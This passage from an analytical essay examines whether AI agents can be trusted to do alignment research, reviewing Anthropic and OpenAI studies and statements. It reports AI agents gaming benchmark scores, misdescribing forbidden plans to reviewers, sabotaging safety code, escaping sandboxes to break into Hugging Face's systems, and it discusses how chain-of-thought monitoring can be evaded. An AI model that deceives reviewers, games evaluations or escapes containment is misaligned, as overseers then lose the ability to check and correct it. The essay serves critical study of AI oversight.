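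It is less clear whether the models kept their abilities. Anthropic's summary says Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". But an appendix to the blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* says the check could only rule out a collapse in abilities. A method passed unless a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, scores fell for all ten failures, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop is small enough to be chance. But if the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the probability of all ten scores falling would be about one in a thousand.

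Changes to the study's title and abstract also suggest second thoughts about its claims. The blog version and a PDF on Anthropic's site both have "Reliably Mitigate" in the title, while the preprint has "Mitigate Well-characterized". The PDF's abstract says the methods work "while preserving general capability", the blog's says "largely preserving", and the preprint's also specifies that the human researchers submitted "one-shot" methods. Judging by this wording, the PDF probably came first and the preprint last.

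The preprint also softens an earlier sentence on why this work is fairly safe to automate. In the earlier wording, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the preprint, benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance decide it, rather than open-ended human judgement. This is more accurate, since people chose the benchmarks, after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each. If they had chosen badly, the agents would have optimised the wrong thing. The term "well-characterized" also limits the claim. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures are so new or rare that they have no benchmark, so the agents would have nothing to improve against.

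### The human comparison

For seven of the ten failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then implemented and scored. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the people were paid $150.

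Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The agents could see a score and try again, while the people submitted one idea and never saw its score. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it. For example, if 150 equally good methods were each scored with a typical random error of 3 points, the luckiest would score about 8 points too high. The researchers add that people at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

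Anthropic's chart of the deception results makes the agents' lead over people look bigger than it is. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average over all the human ideas. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so at least one person's untested idea must have closed well over half of the gap. A fairer test would let people test and revise their ideas, or stop the agents after one attempt.

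In another test, the researchers started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and both sets did about equally well. The agents may not need a person to tell them where to start, at least on problems with a large literature. They mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier work. It is harder to say how they would do on a problem nobody has written about.

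### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In both experiments so far, strong agents improved much weaker models, but the plan for automated alignment eventually requires weaker models to improve stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on an index of general capability. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had all of its alignment training.

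This experiment resembles one step from Agent N to Agent N+1, and it worked better than a sceptic might have guessed. But Sonnet 5 didn't have to do the hardest part of that step, deciding which failures mattered and whether the resulting model was safe to release, because people had already chosen what to measure. Sonnet 5 also worked directly to improve the Petri score that the researchers then reported, and no separate audit confirmed the result. The researchers did reject any data that made the model better at noticing when it was being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

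Anthropic says this was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but the comparison isn't fair because the two do different jobs. Chen and colleagues caution that their finding covers only the ten failures and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also haven't tested whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which such a model would normally undergo.

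They also worry about speed. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and was easy to score. More dangerous failures may show up only after a model has worked by itself for days, so each experiment would take days too. Capabilities research usually gets quicker feedback, so it could pull ahead even if automated alignment research keeps working. In terms of the two thresholds, *c* would rise faster than *a*.

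### How often the agents cheated

Chen and colleagues expected the agents to cheat, so after the runs a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning. Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by describing it misleadingly. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

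The eight misleading descriptions are the smallest group, but they matter most for the bootstrapping objection. Resubmitting a model games a score, whereas misdescribing a plan to get it approved misleads a reviewer about research, and AI-assisted alignment research relies on reviewers.

The 39 cases are a minimum, since the monitor may have missed others. If it caught half of the cheating, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but says this might not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

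*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites much higher rates on impossible programming tasks, 45% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 29% for GPT-5.5, but these rates vary with the prompt and the model. Opus 4.7's rate falls to 12.5% when the prompt tells it not to cheat. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 made false claims in 29% of samples. The previous model, GPT-5.4, had done so in only 7%.

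Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The model made these attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

These rates can't be compared directly. The 45% is a share of tasks that have no honest solution, the 2.4% is a share of research attempts, and the 0.01% is a share of everything the model was monitored doing, most of which gave it no reason to cheat. The rates also don't show that newer models are more honest. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that in tests of agentic coding the model went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

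The impossible tasks may be the more relevant test for alignment research, because nobody knows in advance whether an agent can solve a given alignment problem in the time available. An agent that is told to find a solution and can't is in much the same position as a model given an unsolvable programming task, except that the testers of the programming task know that any claim of success is false. Other tests examine whether models deliberately undermine safety research. In Anthropic's case studies from mid-2026, models from several developers sabotaged code or falsified the labels used to monitor AI.

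### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle research that cannot be scored automatically. They took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike the kind it was built to handle. Claude Opus 4.8 agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a publishable paper on each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

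The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper 2 and the detector paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing equipment. Most of the researchers' collaborators had expected them to fail at this. The reviewers also thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but problems began when those ideas didn't work immediately.

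The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap". An agent that reasoned this way in a safety assessment might run a few tests for scheming, find none, and report that the model was not scheming.

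Feedback from AI reviewers didn't fix the papers. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the experiments. They also gave too much weight to one lenient outside tool that had rated their early drafts favourably. The reviewing system may have recognised bad research that the agents couldn't avoid producing, but because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would have rejected good papers too.

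The researchers found no significant reward hacking. If anything, the agents were too ready to abandon an exciting claim for a dull negative result. Five times, a helper agent made up or misreported a result, and each time the agent in charge noticed and corrected it. The agents seem to have been honest but to have had poor research judgement, a weakness that a test for scheming would not have revealed.

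Chen and colleagues used the same model, Opus 4.8, and got much better results. The two studies differed in tools, time and standard for success, but the most obvious difference is that Chen's agents got a score after every attempt, so they could tell when a method had failed and move on. The agents in the Princeton experiment had to judge for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had merely tested it badly, and they often got this wrong. Alignment research requires many such judgments, so success on the ten benchmarks is weak evidence that the same agents could be trusted with the rest of the field.

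In the experiment, people also checked AI research successfully, but under very favourable conditions. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew what good answers looked like. A developer could recreate these conditions for questions that people have already answered, but not for the new ones it needs an automated researcher to solve.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two papers, and that the reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and weren't allowed to report only that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and they say this could have affected the design. When the team repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different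 software, the model failed in similar ways, though it found a more realistic dataset. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5.

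## How OpenAI's documents have answered, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's own plan of August 2022 lists the bootstrapping objection last among its limitations. Four years later, the company's chief scientist made much the same concession. By then, some of OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox and broken into another company's systems.

### The 2022 plan

In *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI wrote that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was probably very hard. It aimed instead for a "sufficiently aligned" system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Such systems would help people align their successors and gradually take over the research, until people could "off-load almost all of the cognitive labor" to them. OpenAI accepted premise 1, since it wanted to use the AI's research to determine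 how to train the next system.

OpenAI argued that the first research system should be easier to align than later ones. The system would need only human-level ability in the fields that alignment research draws on, so it could be narrower than a general-purpose AI. A language model could serve as a starting point because, in OpenAI's view, it learns a lot about human values from internet text and, after its initial training, isn't an independent agent with its own goals. It can also do many of the research tasks as text or code, without unrestricted internet access. OpenAI thus attempted a rebuttal, using these reasons against the equal-difficulty assumption and its claim that research is easier to evaluate than to produce against premise 3.

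OpenAI also conceded that it "might not be fundamentally easier" to align a model that speeds up alignment research than to align artificial general intelligence. Few critics have stated this equal-difficulty assumption so precisely. The least capable useful model might already be too dangerous without proper alignment, in which case "we won't get much help from our own systems". OpenAI therefore both acknowledged the objection and argued against it, but it didn't say how likely it thought the bad case was, or what it would expect to see if that case were true.

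The concession has held up better than the arguments, some of which describe the language models of 2022 and have little to do with alignment research. OpenAI has since trained its models to act as agents that use tools for hours at a time, because an agent that can run an experiment is more useful to a researcher than a model that can only propose one. OpenAI has also stopped aiming for a narrow system.

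### Responses to the 2022 plan

Yudkowsky and Soares had dismissed the plan as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. A reader who took up their invitation to comment was more sympathetic, and thought aligned assistants were a more tractable goal than a complete solution. The reader split the plan into six steps and looked for each in OpenAI's post and in Leike's December 2022 essay defending it. The reader found an adequate account of how to build an assistant, but nothing on how to decide when it was safe to move to a more powerful one.

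The reasoning becomes circular at that step, because the decision depends partly on work by the assistant already in use. The critic imagined a well-meaning researcher whose assistant has doubled the pace of alignment research, and who thinks a slightly larger one would multiply the pace by ten. All the earlier models have been safe, and the current assistants report no serious problem with going ahead, so the researcher builds the larger model and it causes a catastrophe. The assistants don't have to lie for this to happen. The researcher asks them a question they can't answer, and treats their failure to find a problem as evidence that there isn't one.

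The critic also doubted that an assistant's alignment methods would always work on the next model. A system with an IQ of 100 might devise methods that work on a system with an IQ of 102 but fail on one with an IQ of 200, and nobody knows how capable the next model will be. OpenAI had listed a similar problem among the limitations of its approach, that lessons from current models might not carry over if progress came in jumps, but it hadn't said how it would find out whether a jump was coming.

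The critic also objected to the balance of effort, counting about 100 people at OpenAI working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's output would leave that ratio unchanged. The critic therefore argued that the plan needed a commitment to use the assistant mostly for alignment, but expected competition to push OpenAI the other way.

### The Superalignment team

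In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to carry out the plan by a deadline. The team would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use a great deal of computing power to run it on the problem of aligning superintelligence. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike gave mid-2027 as the date for solving the problem.

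The announcement went further than the 2022 plan in describing how OpenAI would check whether the automated researcher was trustworthy. The team would train it with scalable oversight and study how far its good behaviour carried over to tasks that people couldn't supervise. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

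The last test is the most interesting because the developer can count its results. Suppose the team makes 50 misaligned models and its methods catch all of them. Methods that miss 6% of such models would still catch all 50 about one time in 22, so the team could be fairly confident that the true miss rate was below 6%. But this rate applies only to the kinds of misalignment the team knows how to create. In Wen and colleagues' study, a detector that worked on planted flaws failed to detect unintended deception.

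The proposal bears on premise 2, since a developer can rely on an untrustworthy system if the developer has a good way to check the system or its work. In 2023, though, OpenAI had a list of tests and no results from them, so it was mostly promising a rebuttal.

The team didn't last long enough to deliver it, but did introduce the weak-to-strong method that Anthropic's agents later worked on. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic the same month.

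### A belief "not yet proven"

*How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI's next general statement, no longer mentioned an automated alignment researcher by name but kept the idea behind it. OpenAI said that "increased intelligence can be harnessed to align superintelligence", that this was "not yet proven", and that later evidence might change its approach.

It offered some evidence: AI-written criticisms had helped people to notice flaws, GPT-4 was helping to write and apply OpenAI's content rules, and OpenAI's o1 model had used its reasoning to improve its own alignment. The first counts against premise 3. But in all three cases people had decided what good behaviour was and could recognise it, whereas the objection is about research where they can't.

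OpenAI also argued that progress is continuous, so developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. If that is right, each step from Agent N to Agent N+1 is small. That helps, but not with errors that go unnoticed at every step, and OpenAI warned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI did not discuss anywhere in the document whether the AI that helps with alignment might itself be untrustworthy. It came closest when it wrote that, if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might release "tools, systems, or technologies developed by the AI rather than the AI itself". A commenter took this to cover a model that OpenAI knew was scheming but kept using internally, under guard, for safety research. The passage doesn't rule out that reading, but a developer that released a scheming model's research would need some way to tell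 whether it was sound. The document doesn't address the objection as it applies to sabotage.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which describes the company's process for preparing for severe risks, put AI self-improvement among the capabilities OpenAI tracks, with evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI was still researching sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, and undermining safeguards, because they didn't yet meet its criteria for tracking. A system would use those abilities to sabotage research. OpenAI was therefore preparing to measure how much AI could speed up AI development before it had mature tests of whether the same AI would do the work honestly.

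### What the agents did in July 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, about a model it had trained to work for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, began to monitor whole sequences of actions, and then restored access for some users.

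This can be read as support for learning from the current system, since OpenAI found the problem and responded. It also shows an undetected error in a safety assessment, because the tests had missed failures that showed up only over long tasks, and automated research consists of long tasks. OpenAI could learn from the mistake because the failures were visible and did limited harm.

*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, an OpenAI policy paper, describes a worse incident that the company discovered that same day. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

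The agents weren't doing alignment research, so the incident is only indirect evidence about research agents. It still bears on premise 2, because a developer that checks an AI's experiments by rerunning them relies on its own computers, logs and stored results. If agents can break into that infrastructure, the developer has to protect it from the AIs whose work it is checking.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company said it was also responding to early evidence that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out extremely dangerous cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had run smaller ones and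 gathered "more evidence of alignment". A reader of the 2022 plan had looked for any sign that OpenAI would hold back its next model until its alignment methods were ready, and in this case OpenAI did hold one back, though only after a break-in.

The new safeguards also depend on AI. A set of classifiers inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI would then need to trust the models doing the defending, so the bootstrapping objection would apply to security as well as alignment research.

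### The company's view of research acceleration

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI published a company statement, *Research acceleration* (2026), and an essay signed by Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Only the statement represents the company's position, and it is more guarded than the essay.

In the statement, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Superalignment team had hoped to use such a researcher to solve the alignment problem by mid-2027, some months before OpenAI now expects to have one.

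OpenAI's target also changed, from an automated alignment researcher in 2023 to an automated AI researcher in 2026, which OpenAI said "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Leike had worried that a system built for alignment research would be close in design to one that speeds up AI progress in general. OpenAI now proposes to build the general system on purpose and use it for both alignment and general AI research, so the balance between them depends on what the company asks it to do.

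OpenAI gave as one reason for the work that automated research "could help us solve alignment", which restates the plan. It also wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement by systems that stay aligned throughout. It said it couldn't assume that alignment would keep pace with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. These are serious admissions, but they fall a little short of acknowledging the objection, because OpenAI didn't say that the AI meant to help find a safe way to get there might give bad advice.

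The statement comes closer to an answer where it says that people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. If that remained true, premise 1 would describe the plan less and less well, because people would be making the decisions that matter. OpenAI's figures suggest that it was true in August. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

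The reviewers weren't yet overwhelmed either. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in its research organisation. If its researchers had done nothing but review, they would have had about 32 hours for every hundred hours of agent work, compared with one hour in Stephen McAleese's example.

But this describes 2026, and OpenAI intends to move beyond it. The same post describes both the human role and the 2028 goal, so the narrowing is temporary. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, in November, the typical researcher's daily use of agents, valued at OpenAI's list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

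In that second post OpenAI added that its reporting "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". It had also moved people towards safety, and the working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The bootstrapping objection doesn't apply to that increase, because it is human effort.

### Pachocki's essay

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, attributed the central difficulty of alignment to generalisation. A model learns values in training, then meets situations unlike any it was trained on, and its developers can't be sure the values will carry over. His example was the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules, even though they had been taught the spirit of those rules elsewhere.

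He wrote that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of generalisation and probably can't develop one soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". He didn't call this circular, but it is the bootstrapping objection. A developer wants the theory to tell whether a more powerful AI will behave well, but may need a more powerful AI to develop the theory.

Pachocki's answer to this was to rely on evidence instead of theory. He thought that being able to test whether alignment methods work was arguably more important, for now, than the methods themselves. OpenAI's main bet has been to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. If training rewards only the result and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. A developer could then read those intentions without a theory of where they came from.

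This would be a good reply to premise 2 if the monitoring were reliable, but Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They are also getting smarter without writing any reasoning down. He was hopeful about combining this monitoring with tools that look inside the model, but still expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress.

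OpenAI has also had trouble keeping its own rule. It disclosed that automated graders had accidentally seen the models' reasoning in some of its training runs. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had done no damage. That is reassuring about those runs, but outsiders could check the claim only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

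Pachocki also warned that a model that generally thinks "aligned" thoughts can learn to bend them to justify whatever achieves its goal, if developers train it hard enough to achieve very difficult goals. A research agent trained to produce alignment results could come to reason this way about its own evidence. This would differ from both scheming and an ordinary mistake, and a reviewer who read the agent's reasoning might find it sincere.

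Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, also noticed a circularity in the essay. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) pointed to Pachocki's remark that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He took this to mean that the answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI, and thought OpenAI hadn't entirely resolved the problem. This circularity is different because it concerns an arms race, and it would remain even if every defensive system were perfectly trustworthy. Pachocki also qualified the argument immediately, writing that it must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

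Pachocki proposed directing automated research at alignment and monitoring, with people still involved, while coordinating with other developers to slow down. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Slowing down gives people more time to check the research, which weakens premise 3, and keeps capabilities from getting as far ahead in the meantime, but it refutes none of the premises. Someone who thought the objection was probably correct might recommend the same thing, so the essay belongs under acknowledgement.

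According to the company statement, after OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. On these figures, the total across the workloads OpenAI analysed dropped by only about 2%. A limit on the most dangerous model therefore needn't slow a company's research much, unless it also covers how the company uses the freed chips.

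### Safety cases, sandboxes and monitors

Three weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI could soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

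According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat, measure how often a model realises it is being tested, hide the model's reasoning from automated graders, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Developers should also use AI agents, alongside human checks, to clean the training data. Agents that clean a successor's data can pass on their own biases, though the human checks would catch some of them.

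A safety case requires an overall safety assessment, the fuzziest task in the field. The guidelines specify what evidence to collect, but not how much of the judging OpenAI would leave to AI, or how anyone would find a mistake that both the AI and its reviewers had missed. They also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside the company. They don't meet the test for a rebuttal, because they list precautions without an argument that those precautions are enough.

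In the meantime OpenAI was relying more on containing its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during training the company depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring, with no live internet access. The clearest change since 2022 is that OpenAI, which had hoped for a research system it could trust, now describes how to work with one it cannot yet fully trust.

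The containment has already failed at least once, in September, when a model in training used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days and has since built a system that can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

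The monitoring did better. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. The September breach is stronger evidence than the replay because it was new, whereas OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face incident.

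These systems watch for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive acts and attempts to get round safeguards, but bad research involves none of these. An agent that designs an honesty test its successor can recognise, or recommends ending a line of work that would have exposed a flaw, breaks no rule and stays inside its sandbox. Containment addresses the fear that an untrusted research agent will do damage while it works, but it does little to show whether the developer can use what the agent writes.

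The way OpenAI divides up its safeguards raises a further difficulty. It relies most on containment during training, and gives more weight to alignment and system-level controls once employees start using a model for practical work. At that stage, IT之家 reports, staff can give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages and code. Much of the automated research presumably happens at that stage too. If so, OpenAI starts to rely more on the model's alignment just as the model starts to help with the research meant to establish that alignment.

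### Outside assessors and a limit on capability

Some of OpenAI's answers from late 2026 involve outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent organisations will have access to OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and staff. Apollo Research will examine whether the models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training.

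Under Premise 2, a developer can rely on an untrustworthy system if someone else has checked its work, and OpenAI is arranging for outsiders to do some of that checking. Apollo's task addresses sabotage, and Transluce's addresses undetected error, a problem OpenAI's other documents hardly mention. Outsiders who start from different assumptions are also less likely to share the company's blind spots. But the four organisations had only just begun. They will examine the models and the tests, not every piece of research the models produce, and the volume of that research is growing much faster than the organisations can.

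On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, went further in a joint post. As A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They argued that even an aligned system could be difficult to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

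People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor the model. Pachocki had called for something similar eight days earlier.

This proposal changes the plan more than any of OpenAI's other replies. The objection depends on a successor so capable that people can't check the research behind it. If developers stopped at the point where people could no longer follow what the models were doing, they would never have to rely on research they couldn't check. The proposal narrows the plan and, unlike the narrowing in September, is meant to bind other companies as well. Nobody had yet agreed to it, and OpenAI was still aiming for an automated researcher by 2028.

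To decide where a model stands, OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that Pachocki accepts that companies can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's numbers.

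Perplexity is a suitable measure for one of the worries in *An Alien Mind*. A model that predicts text better tends to be smarter before it writes any reasoning down, and reading its chain of thought can't reveal that part of its ability. A threshold based on perplexity might therefore warn developers that chain-of-thought monitoring was about to get weaker, but it would miss a model that had become dangerous by reasoning for longer.

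Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as people grow more confident in safety and alignment methods, and OpenAI plans for AI to do more and more of the research behind that confidence. If a future model helps produce the evidence that its successor can safely cross the next threshold, the bootstrapping objection applies to that evidence as it did to the 2022 plan. Whoever sets the limits would have to decide how much of that evidence people must first check themselves. InfoCom notes that the post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

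## How Anthropic's documents have answered, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's researchers have stated the bootstrapping objection more plainly than the company has. Several discussed it between 2024 and early 2026, mostly in essays that give their own views. The company didn't raise it in its 2023 general statement, but came close to stating it in June 2026.

### The 2023 statement

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic compared people supervising a very capable AI to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. It worried that people couldn't supply enough accurate feedback to train such a system. It thought the only solution was for AI systems to help with supervision, so that a small amount of good human supervision could become a large amount of good AI supervision.

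This requires an AI supervisor that developers can trust, but Anthropic didn't discuss how they would know whether they had one. It also said that training makes AI systems able to help with alignment research by making them "more honest and corrigible". So AI systems can help only after they have been partly aligned, an order that critics call circular, but Anthropic didn't mention any difficulty with it. Anthropic wasn't yet proposing to hand most of the research to AI. In this document, it therefore left the objection unanswered for AI supervision, but it claimed too little about AI doing alignment research to need an answer there.

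Anthropic came closer to the problem when it considered what good test results would mean. It described an optimistic scenario, in which existing methods are nearly enough, and a pessimistic one, in which nobody can control a system much smarter than people. If its research went well, it expected to produce models that look aligned even on very hard tests. That could happen in the best scenario, but also in one of the worst, since a model skilled at deception would pass the same tests.

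Suppose a developer thinks the odds are four to one that a model is aligned. If aligned models pass the tests 99% of the time and deceptive models pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the odds only to about 4.2 to one. Anthropic hoped that interpretability could distinguish aligned models from deceptive ones, and called this a "big, risky bet".

It also suggested training models on the steps they take rather than the results they achieve. A model would have to justify each step to a human expert, so people could follow its work even if it became somewhat better at it than they were. This would be a reply to premise 3. But a model rewarded for convincing an expert may learn to be convincing when it is wrong, as the models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

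### Bowman's checklist

Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety group at Anthropic, divided the development of superhuman AI into three stages in *The Checklist* (2024). He called the middle one "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", using the homework metaphor with which Yudkowsky had attacked AI-assisted alignment research. Bowman wrote that nothing in the essay was a firm commitment by Anthropic, and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

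The middle stage begins when AI can replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research, and ends when AI becomes broadly superhuman. Bowman thought that by then developers must have solved the core problems of alignment "fully, perfectly", or achieved something almost as hard, such as corrigibility. He expected them to rely largely on automated researchers of about human ability for this work.

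Bowman didn't think the AI systems doing the research had to be perfectly aligned. He reasoned that developers wouldn't trust them with the very highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. Developers would also have safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even from a model that was trying to cause it. The essay counts as a rebuttal under his own name because it gives reasons for rejecting the equal-difficulty assumption.

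Bowman's first reason doesn't fit well with the rest of his plan. The automated researchers would do much of the work of making superhuman AI safe, and few tasks have higher stakes. People could keep the final decision, but they would base it on the automated researchers' work. Bowman gave people the job of keeping enough "situational awareness" to judge how the research was going. He mostly assumed they could, because he expected AI at this stage to succeed in human-like ways that people could at least loosely follow.

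Bowman also wanted a separate team at Anthropic to challenge the company's safety claims, and its board to approve major decisions, ideally with outside organisations that the public trusted. He considered the need for such organisations the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic couldn't address directly.

In the discussion of *The Checklist*, a reader complained that Bowman hadn't named any concrete research that might solve alignment perfectly. The reader thought few plausible candidates existed and that all of them would probably fail. The reader wanted developers instead to build AI systems that can replace top human experts and that people can safely defer to, even on questions nobody can check, and then to wait several years before building anything much smarter.

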